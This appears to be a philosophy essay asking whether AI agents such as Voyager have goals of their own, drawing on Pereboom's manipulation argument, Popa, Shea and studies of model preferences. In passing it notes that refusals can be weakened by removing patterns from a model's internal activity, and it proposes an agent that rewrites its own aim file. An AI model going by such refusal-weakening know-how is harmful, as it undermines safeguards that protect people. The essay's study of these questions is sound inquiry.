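Derk Pereboom's 2001 manipulation argument concerns a man called Plum who murders White for selfish reasons. In the first of four stories, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, he gets the same character from a strict upbringing, and in the fourth, from ordinary causes in a deterministic world. Most people excuse Plum in the first story. Pereboom argues that no difference between one story and the next is big enough to make Plum responsible, so he isn't responsible in the last story either.

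One reply is that Plum is responsible in every story, because he acts on reasons that he endorses. Another is that he is responsible only in the last story, because nobody there has planned what he will do. Pereboom answers that Plum would be no more responsible if he had been controlled by a machine that arose by accident instead of by the neuroscientists.

Voyager's program sends GPT-4 the aim again with each request for a task, so if someone changed the aim halfway through a game, the next task would follow the new one. Although Voyager's makers wrote the aim in advance, this is closer to moment-by-moment control than to the case of the Plum whom scientists programmed once. That makes it hard to regard Voyager as the source of its aim.

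However, the argument is about whether Plum deserves blame. In every story he means to kill White and does so for a reason, since otherwise the killing would not be murder. So an implanted aim may count against free choice without counting against intention.

### Borrowed goals

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), Popa makes the most detailed case that an AI system's goals are not its own. She distinguishes operating without human intervention from pursuing goals, or even setting them, in some environment. She accepts that a system might set its own goals, but argues that these would be sub-goals that help achieve what its designers want. This describes Voyager's tasks very well, although Popa was writing two years before Voyager.

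Her main example is a program that monitors people's mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it, and when the signs are unclear, it tends to overestimate the user's risk of self-harm. To explain this caution fully, we have to mention that the program's designers wanted people to seek help, as well as how the software works. But we can explain an animal's goals, such as surviving and reproducing, without mentioning a designer.

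Popa thinks this would still be true of artificial creatures that could reproduce. Scientists might give them this ability because it was cheaper than making each generation from scratch, and the offspring would then exist to serve the research. She concludes that AI systems can be agents in a minimal sense, but that moral responsibility lies with the people who design and use them.

Others have reached similar conclusions. Science and Culture Today's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026) quotes Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland, who write that today's AI systems "generally lack goal systems of their own". Human brains, by contrast, have systems that can maintain a goal for a decade or more. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, Shea (2026) argues that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have real purposes, but that people impose them, and that only living things currently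 have purposes of their own. He does not think that having such purposes depends on being made of living material, and he sees "tiny hints" that AI systems could develop them too.

The obvious reply resembles Dennett's argument about meaning. People didn't invent their basic ends either, but got them from evolution, parents and teachers. If an end with an outside source couldn't be someone's own, nobody would have basic ends of their own.

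Popa can answer that evolution has no goals, so people's ends can't be sub-goals of anyone else's. This is a real difference, but upbringing narrows it. Suppose a couple have a daughter because they want someone to take over the family shop, and bring her up to love shopkeeping. Her love of it serves their purposes, but it would be strange to say that it isn't hers. The difference would also narrow if Popa's artificial creatures went on reproducing for thousands of generations after the project ended. Their behaviour would be explained increasingly by what had helped their ancestors survive, and less by the scientists' reasons.

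Another possible difference is that an animal has to meet some of its goals to survive. If it doesn't eat, it dies, and there is no longer anything with goals. Voyager's character also has a hunger bar, but the program leaves it out of its requests to GPT-4 for new tasks until the character has completed 15 of them. GPT-4 runs just as well whether the character eats or starves. This difference may be why it seems natural to say that an animal's goals matter to it. But people also have goals that don't help them survive, such as climbing dangerous mountains, and these are no less their own. And an engineer could build a robot that had to find its own electricity, though its owner might still have set all its other goals.

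The shopkeepers' daughter can also reject the aim she was given, which Voyager can't do. At 30 she may notice that what she likes about the shop is looking after its elderly customers, decide that she would do more good as a nurse, and leave. Her parents probably taught her the values she used to criticise their plan, but she could still use those values to reject it. Voyager can give up on a task after four failed rounds, but its overall aim stays the same. This difference is a better reason to say that Voyager only borrows its goals than where its aim came from, and the difference doesn't depend on whether an agent is alive.

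It also suggests an experiment. Engineers could store the aim in a file that GPT-4 could rewrite, then let Voyager discover that exploring was destroying villages. Rewriting the file would not be enough, because a language model may change almost any text when asked to review it. The revision would have to depend on the damage, disappear if exploring turned out to be harmless, and guide later tasks even when those tasks offered fewer discoveries. If Voyager did all this, someone could still say that it was applying values from GPT-4's training, but the daughter was also applying values from her own training.

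### Preferences that a model brings with it

Voyager's instructions make it hard to tell whether GPT-4 has aims of its own, so researchers have also asked language models to make choices without giving them an aim. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues offered models many pairs of possible outcomes and recorded which outcome they preferred in each pair. A model that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has no consistent ranking. Larger models chose more consistently, and their choices fitted a single scale of value better. The researchers could also predict the preferences from the models' internal activity.

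Mvaleadvocate, in *AI Wants Things and That Freaks a Lot of People Out*, compares results like these with a monkey that keeps choosing one kind of fruit. We would call that evidence of a preference, and it is hard to see why the same reasoning should never apply to a model. But the monkey will probably choose the same fruit whether that fruit is on the left or the right, while Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that models' apparent values could change considerably with the format of the question. Goldstein and Levinstein, who are sympathetic to the idea that models have beliefs, think the evidence about models' dispositions to act is inconclusive.

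Consistent choices are evidence that a model has a ranking which guides them, but even perfect consistency wouldn't show whether the model could find fault with that ranking. A chess program, for example, ranks every position it scores without circular preferences, but programmers chose the scoring.

An experimenter could look for preferences in Voyager by deleting its aim and asking GPT-4 what to do next, with many wordings and starting places. If Voyager kept collecting resources, that might be because it preferred to, or because most writing about Minecraft is about collecting resources. She could then describe a new game in which the usual advice was useless, and see whether anything about Voyager's choices stayed the same.

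### Refusing a task

Developers train models to refuse some requests, so a refusal could simply show that one trained target took priority over another, even when the model seems to be judging an end and rejecting it. GPT-4 refused to translate the instructions for making C-4 once the user named the explosive, and one of the agents in July 2026 decided that the attack on Hugging Face was malicious and took no part. Researchers can also weaken refusals by removing certain patterns from a model's internal activity.

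Neither point settles the matter. Parents train children not to steal, and alcohol can weaken an adult's scruples, yet adults still sometimes refuse to steal because they judge it wrong. We learn more by looking at what the refusal depends on. Suppose a nurse asks which dose of a drug is lethal so that she can set an alarm on a pump, and a man asks in innocent words for his ex-wife's new address. A model that refuses the nurse and helps the man is reacting to alarming words, whereas one that helps the nurse and questions the man is responding to what the information is for.

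That would still leave open whether the model was judging its aim of avoiding harm or only applying it skilfully. The July agent is interesting here because its task and the other agents' messages both pushed it towards joining in. But one refusal among so many agents is weak evidence, and the July agent's training had presumably also given it reasons to refuse. A test like the one with engines on the lake would give better evidence if it used cases where the developers' own rules conflicted in a way they hadn't foreseen.

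If GPT-4 judged that there was no good reason to explore further, Voyager could not act on that judgment. The loop that Wang and colleagues published has steps for a task that succeeds and a task that fails, but none for declining to continue, so the program would still require GPT-4 to propose a task.
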